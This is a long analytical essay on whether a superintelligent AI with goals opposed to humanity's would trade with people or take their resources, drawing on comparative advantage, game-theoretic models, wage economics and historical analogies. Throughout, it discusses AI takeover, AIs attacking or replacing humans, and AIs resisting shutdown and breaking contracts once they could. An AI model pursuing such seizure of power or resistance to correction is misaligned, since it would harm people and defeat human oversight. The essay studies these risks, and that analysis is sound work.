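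This is good evidence that developers will build AIs that work hard, but weaker evidence that they will build AIs that never finish. A customer who asks for a bridge design wants the AI to put a lot of effort into it and then stop, as the chess engine Stockfish does at checkmate. Yudkowsky makes a stronger argument that if companies keep building superintelligences, one that wants the whole Sun would be enough to destroy the human habitat, unless an earlier and more modest one prevents it. The expansion doesn't require a single AI in charge, either. As a commenter on Soares's post observed, several AIs could divide the Sun among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

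An AI might instead have a goal with a threshold and accept any plan that was good enough, which researchers call satisficing. Yudkowsky objects that such a goal doesn't rule out building a more ambitious successor. Suppose an AI wants at least a 99% chance of a warm house. It could meet that threshold by fixing the boiler, or by building a second AI that devotes the galaxy to keeping the house warm. Even an AI that wanted to minimize its own effort might build the second AI, because that could be the easiest plan.

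The objection shows only that a satisficer could build such a successor, not that it would. Fixing the boiler would also be good enough, and is simpler. An AI that understood it could lose control to a successor might avoid building one, since Bostrom expects most AIs to value keeping their goals unchanged as a means of achieving them. But if each upgrade had a 1% chance of producing an AI with unlimited ambitions, the chance that at least one in a hundred upgrades did so would be about 63%. Such an AI would be unlikely to change back.

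Yudkowsky's remaining argument is about goals that nobody designed. If training gives an AI a jumble of a hundred wants, he thinks at least one will probably apply to the whole world and have no upper limit, because a want needs extra machinery to make it stop at a certain distance, date or amount of effort. A little more energy would always satisfy that want a little more, so it would be enough to make the AI enclose the Sun even if the others were satisfied.

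Plenty of people want a quiet life, so they seem to be a counterexample. Yudkowsky answers that nobody has offered them the universe, so we can't infer much from the fact that they don't ask for it. He grants that some would still do nothing with it. His answer is reasonable, but it leaves us with little evidence either way about how common unlimited wants are.

The same argument also gives some reason for hope. If an AI wants a hundred different things, some of them might concern people, especially after training on so much human writing. Even a weak desire of this kind could outweigh the value of capturing the one part in two billion of the Sun's light that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky thinks such a desire is very unlikely to keep people alive and well, but he can't rule that out just by pointing out that the AI would also want more energy.

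Soares's argument concerns only an AI with no desire at all to spare people. Christiano accepts that such an AI could kill everyone incidentally. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks it might do so by boiling the oceans, or because people were mildly in its way. Both sides agree that people would probably die under such an AI.

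## The case that a superintelligence would trade with people

An AI that cared nothing for people would destroy their habitat for a trivial gain, but it would also look after them if they were worth even slightly more to it than the resources they used. The case for trade is that people might be worth that much, even if the AI could do every human job better than any human.

### Comparative advantage

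The argument relies on a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Yudkowsky doubts that the principle will help us, since it didn't protect horses from cars or Native Americans from European settlers. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, his essay on the subject, explains the principle using two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

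| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning that it can make either with less labour than Sylvania. Without trade, Freedonia needs 18 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 8 hours to make 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 30 and 20. If they trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country still ends up with 30 of both, but Freedonia has saved an hour and Sylvania has saved five.

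Both countries gain from trade because their opportunity costs differ. The opportunity cost of making something is what the producer could have made instead. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, so it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs even though it makes them more slowly. Trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off, and in Yudkowsky's example they trade at 2.

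If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it made, so the same swap would still benefit both countries. The gain would disappear only if the two had exactly the same opportunity costs. An AI being better than us at everything therefore doesn't by itself rule out trade. But while Sylvania would still save five hours, Freedonia would now save only 3.6 seconds, which is less time than it would take to agree on the deal. The trade would be worthwhile for Freedonia only if it could do something quite valuable in 3.6 seconds.

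### Why an AI might hire people

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) gives a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He hires the secretary anyway because he can make more money spending that time on deals.

The venture capitalist is short of time. An AI could get around that limit by copying itself, but each copy would need chips and electricity. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* therefore treats time as the limit on what people can do and computing power as the limit on what AI can do.

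Smith imagines an AI that could use a certain amount of computing to produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor would produce $200. The AI could use the same computing to produce $2,000 of value as an electrical engineer. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patient instead, the total would be higher only if the doctor produced more than $1,200 doing something else, which she can't.

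Readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that a world with more AI would be richer and would find more valuable things for AI to do, so the opportunity cost of using AI would keep rising. His reply holds only if the supply of computing can't keep up with demand. If somebody could provide the extra computing for $100, the AI could do five times the doctor's work in addition to the engineering, so nobody would pay her more than $20 for her work.

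Smith accepts that his argument needs a condition of this kind. In his 2026 repost of the essay, he complains that many readers thought he was promising everyone a good job, when he had said only that good jobs were possible if something limited AI without limiting people. Computing could be such a limit because people don't need chips to live, but energy could not because people need it too.

He offers some evidence that the limit on chips is real. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much, so he infers that something other than energy makes chips hard to produce. But that evidence is about human engineers, and a superintelligence would be better at engineering and might find a much easier way to make chips.

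In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman thinks Smith is too taken with the theory's beauty to notice that its simplifying assumptions fail when AI is very capable. Smith assumes that people own the AIs and receive the profits. He also recommends laws to stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need, but nobody could enforce them against an AI that had taken over.

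Trade doesn't require people to own the AI, however. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so it would always have a use for another chip. If chips were scarce, using one to control a repair robot would leave one fewer to search for primes. The AI might therefore do better to have people look after its servers in exchange for something like a vaccine formula, which they would value highly and it could produce with little effort. It would not have to like them, and becoming more intelligent would not by itself end the arrangement.

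How much the AI saved would depend on how much computing a repair robot needed. A fruit fly can find food, dodge a hand and land on a ceiling with about 140,000 neurons, so a superintelligence could probably design a robot that needed very little computing. People would then have to work for very little to compete with it.

Salib and Goldstein also think people might keep an absolute advantage in some jobs for longer than we expect, for example because robots' hands are less sensitive than ours. They don't expect this to last forever. But an AI that took over before it had enough robots would need people to run its mines, power stations and chip factories, so it would have good reason to keep those people alive until it could replace them.

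### Ants that could talk

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) answers the usual comparison with ants by listing jobs they could do for us if we could talk to them. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, spy on people, and keep pests off crops, which farmers have used them for since about AD 400. We can kill ants and take their crumbs, but we couldn't get most of this work from them by force.

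She estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5, since ants might want more than enough to live on before they gave up foraging. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony could move about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs dropped in a small cafeteria probably weigh less than 50 grams. So the ants could clean the floor for about $5 a day, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner in the United States. The figures are rough, but she deliberately chose a job in which ants have little advantage over people.

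Ants can't understand us, and they may lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. Even very simple communication would benefit both sides, for example if ants understood that we would put a plate of honey in the garden once they all left the kitchen.

People can already talk to AIs and, unlike ants, can remember a bargain. A superintelligence might have many ideas we could never grasp, but it could make a deal with us without using them. Grace points out that being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would achieve a lot.

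People are worse placed than ants in another respect. Ants can do things we can't, such as work inside a narrow pipe, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything people can at some point. Grace accepts that we would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us, and wonders whether AIs might want to trade with ants for longer than with people. But she sees no reason why AIs should stop needing us as soon as they become very powerful, so we might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

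Communication doesn't guarantee trade, either. A shepherd can tell his dog where to drive the sheep, but he owns the dog and decides what it gets in return.

A superintelligence could get on with other work while it waited for people to reply, so their slowness need not rule out trade. During a one-minute conversation, an AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do about two years' worth of human thinking. It could leave the conversation to a small program that used hardly any computing.

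Unreliability is a more serious problem. People fall ill, forget things and lie, and some would sabotage the work of an AI that had taken over their world. If the AI had to check every server its workers had touched, it might use more computing than they saved it. In Yudkowsky's original example, Freedonia gains one hour, so it would lose from the trade if it had to spend two hours inspecting Sylvania's hot dogs. An AI could choose its workers carefully and give them jobs that were easy to check, which might make it worth trading with some people, but not necessarily with all eight billion.

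### Useful species

Many animals benefit from being useful to a stronger species without making any agreement with it. Brennan-Marquez gives the example of bees in *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, responding to Bostrom's parable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant. Bostrom leaves the ending open, but it seems likely to be bad for the sparrows.

In Brennan-Marquez's parable, set in 10,000 BC, some scholarly bees predict that humans will become immensely powerful and might wipe out bees, on purpose or by accident. The bees are right that there is some risk, but they overlook pollination. By the time humans can exterminate bees, humans know that bees pollinate their crops and would be hard to replace, so they protect them. Brennan-Marquez thinks an AI might protect people for the same reason, or merely because people might turn out to be useful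 later.

He gives another example from the Ethiopian highlands, where monkeys called geladas let wolves wander among them and the wolves leave the young geladas alone. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the geladas make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents. So even a predator may leave easy prey alone if it gains more by doing so.

Brennan-Marquez illustrates what people might do for an AI by imagining one that wants to collect a rare orchid. It could build robots to search the world for the orchid, or it could pay people to look. It could also work out where the orchids grow and pay people only to pick them. People already have eyes, hands and legs, so the AI wouldn't have to build them.

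That saving might not last, because once an AI had designed one good orchid-picking robot, it could make as many as it liked. Bees are safe partly because our substitutes for them are so poor. Farmers in parts of China pollinate pear trees by hand with brushes, which is slow work. If someone invented a cheap machine that pollinated better than bees, farmers would lose their main reason to look after bees. A superintelligence would be very good at inventing such machines. The parable is therefore not much comfort unless people could do something for it that was hard to replace even with its technology, and finding orchids doesn't seem hard enough to replace.

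Being useful also doesn't give a species much say in how it lives. A beekeeper may take the honey and replace it with sugar syrup, and the bees can't bargain for better terms.

### Contracts with AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, so that people and AIs can enforce agreements with each other. These rights are meant to protect people by giving AIs something to lose. Companies already have them, although they aren't human and often have goals that people outside them don't share.

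They begin with a world in which AIs have no such rights. The AIs' goals conflict with ours, and they are strong enough to threaten us but not to be sure of winning a war without heavy losses. People would like to shut them down or retrain them, and the AIs know it. Each side can either attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The numbers below are in arbitrary units of value, and only their relative sizes matter.

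| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. People face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if both kept the peace.

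A peace treaty alone wouldn't prevent conflict between people and an AI. If the AI broke the treaty and won, there would be no courts left to enforce it and perhaps no people left to bring a case. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either. It would benefit AIs only at people's expense, so an AI would doubt that people would keep honouring it.

Small deals are easier to enforce. Suppose an AI agrees to design a vaccine in return for some computing time. Without a contract, each side is tempted to take what the other provides and give nothing back. A court can enforce a contract by making the side that cheats pay compensation.

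| | Without an enforceable contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the deal** | 3 each | 3 each |
| **One keeps it and the other cheats** | 0 for the one who keeps it, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| **Neither keeps it** | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a contract, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but a contract makes keeping the deal the better choice. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue over harm, so that people couldn't threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

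An AI could gain 5,000 from a successful surprise attack and only 3 from one deal, but an attack ends the game, while the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 deals, each side has made 5,001, more than it could have made by attacking. Peace can therefore become the better choice even for an AI that cares only about its own goals.

The model depends a lot on the AI's patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just require more deals. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal were worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. With their numbers, trade beats a surprise attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. That allows a discount of up to about 20% a year if deals are daily, but less than 1% a year if they are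 monthly. Bigger profits from each deal would allow a larger discount.

Peace would also be harder to keep if the trade had a foreseeable end. If both sides knew roughly when people would stop being useful, the AI would have less and less to lose by attacking as that time approached. People would know this and have reason to strike first, which would give the AI a reason to strike even earlier. Even without a known end, peace requires some trust, because an AI that expects people to attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think the high rewards of trade would make peace the more likely outcome.

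They support this with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings suggest that commerce can make people less willing to fight, but both concern groups that could do each other serious harm.

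Salib and Goldstein show why that matters with an example. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. An AI that was certain to win and would destroy almost nothing could expect nearly 100%. It would have no reason to settle for a share unless it gained more by trading with people than by taking what they had.

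Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that powerful if it no longer gained from trade. Their proposal is more promising before any AI reaches that point. An AI that grew rich through contracts might never need to seize power, and people would have property and paid work in the meantime. It is harder to say whether the AI would keep honouring those contracts once it could safely break them, because no court could then enforce them.

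## Whether a superintelligence would gain more by taking than by trading

The theorem of comparative advantage compares trading only with leaving each other alone, so we can't use it to predict whether an AI would trade with humans or rob them if no court could make it keep its contracts.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that both parties go on existing, keep what they own, and can refuse a bad deal. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* drops the last assumption by imagining an evil double of Ricardo, in whose model England has conquered Portugal. England's dictator would still do best to have the Portuguese make whatever they were comparatively good at, but he would decide whether they gained from it. In Ricardo's own model, the Portuguese could refuse a deal and go back to supporting themselves, whereas in the evil double's model they would die if they refused.

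In an example with two imaginary countries, Freedonia saves one hour of work out of 26 by trading buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. If Sylvania could not refuse, Freedonia could take the hot dogs, send nothing back and save nine hours.

Freedonia would still want the Sylvanians alive to make hot dogs. But if it could also take their land, it might prefer to clear them off and use the land itself. Yudkowsky makes this point about European settlers in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The settlers didn't necessarily stand to profit more from Native Americans' labour than from their land. An AI that could take anything would likewise compare the value of people's work with what it could do with the resources they used.

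### A living wage in kilowatt-hours

A person can gain from trade and still starve. A human body needs 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food a day. A fit labourer can do about 75 watts of mechanical work for eight hours, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours, and an electric motor can do the same work with about 0.7. Leaving aside what it takes to build the motor, an AI would therefore give the labourer at most 0.7 kilowatt-hours for a day's work, less than a third of the food he needs. If it gave him 0.6, both would be better off than without the trade, but he would still starve.

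Human wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and employers would have to pay the survivors more. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that AIs would remove this floor, since they could fill the dead workers' jobs. The lowest possible wage would then depend on how much energy an AI needs.

People might earn more by thinking than by digging, at least for a while. A commenter on *what about the horses*, an essay that expects people to keep their jobs, objects that the 100 watts a person needs could run AI systems that did the job much better. That isn't obviously true of today's chips. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ and uses 700 watts, so matching even the lowest estimate would take ten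 chips and 7,000 watts. But few jobs need everything a brain does, and a superintelligence could design better chips.

People also take up land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and a solar farm of that size would generate roughly 20 kilowatts on average, or 480 kilowatt-hours a day. An AI that wanted electricity would give up that much by leaving the land to feed one labourer, whose digging would save it 0.7 kilowatt-hours a day. It could feed him with less electricity by making food in vats. If a tenth of the electricity ended up as food, he would need 24 kilowatt-hours a day, still over 30 times what a motor would use for the same digging.

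### Wages when AI can do every job

Economists have modelled what would happen to wages if AI could do all work. They generally assume that people keep their property and that nobody uses force, so their results are about as favourable to trade as they could be.

In Restrepo's model, people and computers can both do every job, and a worker's pay can't stay above the value of the computing power needed to replicate their work. For example, if a unit of computing produces $2 of output and an hour of a plumber's work takes five units to replicate, the plumber earns at most $10 an hour.

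Restrepo explains why people and AIs wouldn't each specialise, as Ricardo's example might suggest. Suppose people grew all the food and AIs did everything else. The AIs' output would keep growing as people built more computers, but the food supply would hardly grow. Since the economy needs food, AIs would start to produce it too. They would end up doing all the work that growth depends on, though they might leave people some other jobs, such as crafts or hospitality.

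In Restrepo's model, wages wouldn't fall to zero, and on average they would be higher than before AI. He argues that if workers could produce more by living without AI, some of them would already be doing so in an efficient economy. But workers' share of income would shrink towards zero. He cites an estimate that the world's computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Eight billion human brains, at 10¹⁸ operations a second each, would be less than one part in 10²⁶ of that.

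In Restrepo's model, once AI does every kind of work, workers earn exactly what they add to output, so the computers' owners would have the same income if all the workers vanished. If an AI owned the computers, it would therefore lose nothing by giving up trade with people, and it would gain their land.

Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about average wages fails if production also needs something scarce such as land or energy, because people living without AI would have to compete for it. Epoch AI's article builds its forecast on this problem. It uses the production function

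Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Here Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is labour including AIs, K is capital, and W is land, which stays fixed. If labour and capital both grow n times and technology stays the same, wages are multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, a millionfold increase in workers and machines would cut wages by about 75%.

A fourfold improvement in technology would undo that fall, so wages could rise for a long time while AIs kept inventing things. The article predicts that invention will eventually run out, because productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses about wages, and people could also live on dividends,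 benefits or charity.

*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) reports that wages fall to zero as AI capital accumulates without limit, but its production function doesn't imply this. If AI capital could replace workers perfectly, adding more of it would leave wages unchanged. If it could replace them only imperfectly, wages would rise because each worker would have more machinery to work with. Wages fall in models like these only with a further assumption, such as a shortage of land.

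*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) offers a more hopeful view of manual work. Moravec's paradox is that mathematics is easy for computers but walking across a cluttered room is hard. If physical jobs take enough computing, people could keep them for a long time, and workers would keep a meaningful share of income. People would keep those jobs forever only if computing stopped growing or if no amount of computing could do the work. The second condition is hard to believe, because human bodies already do the work on 100 watts.

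All these models concern the distant future, or at least a time when AI can do everything. Until then, people can bargain with their labour. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, models the years to 2030, when AI still needs human labour. In its most extreme scenario, AI leaves wages for cognitive work 11.5% lower than they would otherwise have been, but makes other wages grow faster.

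Humans could lose their bargaining power suddenly. Restrepo considers a case in which computing is plentiful and the only obstacle to automating a job is working out how. People whose skills AI can't yet replicate earn a premium because those skills are scarce, and they lose it as soon as AI learns the last of their tasks. Human bargaining power might therefore be greatest shortly before it disappears. After that, an AI that had promised to share its wealth would have much less reason to keep the promise.

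### Horses and Native Americans

Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at about 26 million around 1915 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. The economic historian Gregory Clark observes that there was always a wage at which every British horse could have kept its job, but that wage wouldn't have paid for the horse's feed. In America, growing feed for horses and mules had also taken up about a quarter of harvested cropland, which farmers could use for something else once they had tractors.

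Horses didn't own themselves, so nobody had to offer them a wage. They also couldn't retrain, invest in tractor companies or vote. *agi will not make labor worthless* gives further reasons to expect people to do better than horses did, including that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, and that people will own AIs and spend the profits on things other people make. Its author calls this outcome plausible rather than certain, and accepts that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that they will earn enough to eat. After a takeover, people would no longer own the AIs, so their position would be much closer to the horses'.

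Native Americans could bargain, and they traded with Europeans on a large scale. Charleston alone exported about 54,000 deerskins a year between 1699 and 1715, most of which came from Native hunters. For a time, Massachusetts accepted wampum, shell beads that Native Americans made, as legal money.

The Choctaw, who lived mostly in what is now Mississippi, sold deerskins to European traders for much of the eighteenth century and ran up debts. In 1805 they gave up about four million acres for $50,500, of which $48,000 went to pay their creditors. In 1830, a few months after Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, they signed away their remaining land in Mississippi, about 11 million acres, and the government moved most of them west.

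The traders wanted the Choctaw to stay and hunt, but cotton planters wanted the land, which was worth far more to them than the deerskins were to the traders. Decades of profitable trade didn't prevent the Choctaw's removal, and debts from that trade helped bring about the first large land sale.

The Choctaw Nation has over 200,000 members today, so a people can survive losing its land. The Choctaw survived partly because the government that removed them had some scruples about killing them all, and partly because they had somewhere else to go, which people would not have if an AI used the whole Earth.

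Strong countries now seldom conquer weak ones for their land. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* suggests several reasons, including that most of a modern country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which are hard to take over intact, and that leaders would struggle to persuade their own public to support a conquest. Few of these reasons would restrain an AI that could do everything people can and had no public to persuade.

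### Trade, theft and taxation

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* also calculates how much more an AI could gain by stealing than by trading. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a cat video. If the person trades one cat video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules the person spent on the video, it could make 500 videos. The essay concludes that if the person can make 100 videos a day and the universe will last one day, the AI would try to seize the person's energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success.

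That figure is too low. At those odds, the AI would gain one video on average by attacking, but a hundred trades would save it 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos. If a failed attack ended the trade and did no other harm, the AI would need at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of success for attacking to be worthwhile.

An AI would have much less reason to take by force if it could lose what it already had. Suppose it had a billion joules a day of its own and would lose everything if an attack failed. It would then need to be about 99.9% sure of winning. A rich AI with strong enemies would therefore be foolish to attack people for their resources. But an AI that had already taken over would be nearly certain to win, so the risk of losing wouldn't deter it.

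The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, which the AI can buy or steal. Thompson considers what the AI would do as people's position gets worse.

| What people can still do | What the AI does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | Trades | If punishing the AI costs people less than the theft |
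| Move to a rival AI's territory | Steals only part of the zinc | If it is patient |
| Produce zinc, but not leave | Taxes them | If it is patient |
| Refuse to produce more than they need | Pays in advance | If it is patient |

In the second and third cases the AI never trades, because taking some of the zinc for nothing is better than paying for it. It leaves people enough to make it worth their while to go on producing. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets each year after that, and T what it gets every year from moderate taxes. Its discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It taxes people if

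δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, s is 5 and T is 40, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.63. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one opportunity to deal with people, so it would steal any zinc they had already produced. They therefore produce only enough for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays first. The AI pays if β is at least I/E, where E is the value of the deal to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is how much it values a gain on delivery compared with one now. Thompson adapted this idea from research on how producers in precolonial Africa dealt with bandits.

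He concludes that an AI would take everything only if it was impatient and people could neither punish it nor leave. This usefully corrects the assumption that the strong always ruin the weak, since a tyrant who lives off his subjects' harvest has good reason to let them plant it.

But Thompson assumes that comparative advantage keeps people's work valuable, and his model leaves out the possibility that the AI clears them off the land and mines the zinc itself. Suppose it could spend 300 on robots that would then produce 60 a year from the same mine, compared with the 40 it gets in taxes. The extra 20 a year would justify the cost if δ were above about 0.93. So the AI would replace people instead of taxing them if it were patient enough, and Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient.

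Refusing to produce a surplus also works only if the AI can't force people to work. Thompson accepts that it might enslave them, but argues that it would then have reason to feed, educate and heal them, and no reason to torture them if that reduced their output. Most people who talk about trading with AIs hope for something much better, and this arrangement would also end once robots were cheaper.

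Thompson suggests that even if an AI needed nothing from people, they could pay it to do less damage to their surroundings. He argues that the worse the damage, the more they would want to find a way to pay. But they would have to offer something the AI valued more than what it gained by doing the damage.

### Better trading partners

Soares's central argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* is that an AI could replace people with something more useful to it. He thinks one big reason people haven't taken cows apart for their materials is that we don't yet know how to turn those materials into something more useful than a cow. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without the animal, and he thinks there may be far fewer cows if they succeed. In the same way, a capable enough AI could take people apart and turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone it wouldn't have to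 pay.

The argument that a superintelligence would gain more by taking than by trading is more convincing if it covers all the resources a person uses, not just the atoms in their body. If the land and energy that support one worker could support a hundred robots, the AI would do better with the robots even if it had no use for the worker's body.

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human and an AI playing chess together now play worse than the AI alone. Doctors who use an AI to help diagnose patients also often do worse than the AI alone. Some people think an AI would value human advice for its diversity, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could get more diverse advice by designing many different AI minds, which would also use less energy.

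The chess and medical examples show that a human can get in the way of an AI doing the same task. A doctor who adds nothing to an AI's diagnosis might still be useful if she saw patients on her own, as in Noah Smith's example, but the AI would have no economic reason to choose her once another machine was cheaper to make and run.

An AI that took over with few robots would still need human workers until it could replace them. But it would have strong reason to make its first robots good at building more robots, so its need for workers might protect people for years or only for months.

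### Property rights among AIs

If there were many AIs, they might need property law to avoid fighting one another. Some people think this would protect humans too. If one AI robbed people because they were weak, the others might fear that they would be next. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have a particular reason to object, since it would one day be weak too. Human societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, even though most of them no longer work and they would be easy to rob.

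Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. If you saw a farmer take eggs from his hen, you wouldn't conclude that he was likely to rob you. They also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They can't predict how or when this would change, but are confident that people would end up in charge.

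A hen can't own anything under human law, though, so nobody thinks the farmer has broken a rule. Taking people's houses would break rules the AIs had grown up with, and that might make other AIs more nervous. American history suggests they could overcome that nervousness. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans had a right to occupy their land but couldn't sell full title to it to private buyers. The ruling gave settlers more certainty about who owned what, and the later removal of the Choctaw didn't make most white landowners fear for their own farms.

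AIs might also have better ways to build trust than watching how others treat the weak. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easy to verify, or jointly build a new AI to look after their shared interests. People couldn't safely join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

The argument from precedent is therefore strongest if AIs can't verify one another's intentions, have roughly equal power and expect to become obsolete. It would be weaker if AIs could write a rule that protected outdated AIs but not people. If one AI controlled everything, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is quite possible, it would have no other AIs to reassure.

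### Being outbid

Even if AIs always respected human property, people could still lose what they need to live. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this might happen. Robots become legal persons, take over nearly all the work and become the world's main producers and customers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. Pollution also rises in some places because it doesn't harm machines. The robots kill some people who resist violently, but most people die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy, without anyone planning to kill them.

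Critch and Tsimerman describe this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Smith also recognises that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food, but he expects governments to prevent it. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman answers that Smith's expectation is a prediction about politics and no longer an economic argument.

If people kept their property, however, many of them would own the land that the AIs wanted. Restrepo points out that even if scarce land pushed wages down, people's total income from wages and rent would still rise. Humanity as a whole could be very rich, but those who had only their labour to sell would be in danger.

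In the Scottish Highlands in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords evicted thousands of tenant families because sheep farmers would pay higher rents. The evictions were mostly legal, and the landlords profited from them. The tenants had lived on that land for generations but didn't own it, so they had to leave when its value rose.

Taxes on land or computing could share the gains with people who owned neither, as long as people controlled the government. Without such help, how well people lived would depend heavily on what they owned. If the AIs' economy doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. A family with a farm or shares in the AIs might keep pace, but a family on a fixed pension might not be able to afford bread, even if the pension was paid in full.

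## Being kept for human knowledge and culture

A superintelligence that had no use for human labour might still have a use for human knowledge. Writers who hope for this often conflate two claims. The first is that an AI would absorb human culture, so that some of what people have made and learned would outlast them. The second is that an AI would keep people alive because it could go on learning from them. The first could easily be true even if everyone died, since records of human culture can survive without people.

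### Heirs to human culture

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early and unusually cheerful case for absorption. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argues that people depend on two inheritances, genes and culture, and that culture has long been moving out of human bodies. Much of it is now in libraries and computers, and machines do more to maintain it every year. He expects human DNA to be "out of a job" once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture will then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

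In Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993), some human habits also last. He imagines machine minds in space that often redesign themselves but can't foresee the results of every change, so they keep a core of time-tested principles, some of which come from human law and ordinary decency. But he expects these principles to evolve too, because minds with more useful ones will spread. He also thinks a mind that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and its "useful thoughts reorganized to serve another's goals". This could be the usual fate, he thinks, of humans who stayed too long on Earth.

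Developers have since trained language models on a large share of what people have published, which makes the claim about culture much easier to believe. A superintelligence descended from those models would start out knowing most of what people have written down. In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) appeals to this shared material as a link between humans and the AI he addresses, which he describes with Moravec's phrase "mind children".

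Knowing a culture is different from carrying it on, though. A historian can know Aztec religion in great detail without wanting to sacrifice anyone.

### Why an AI might want living people

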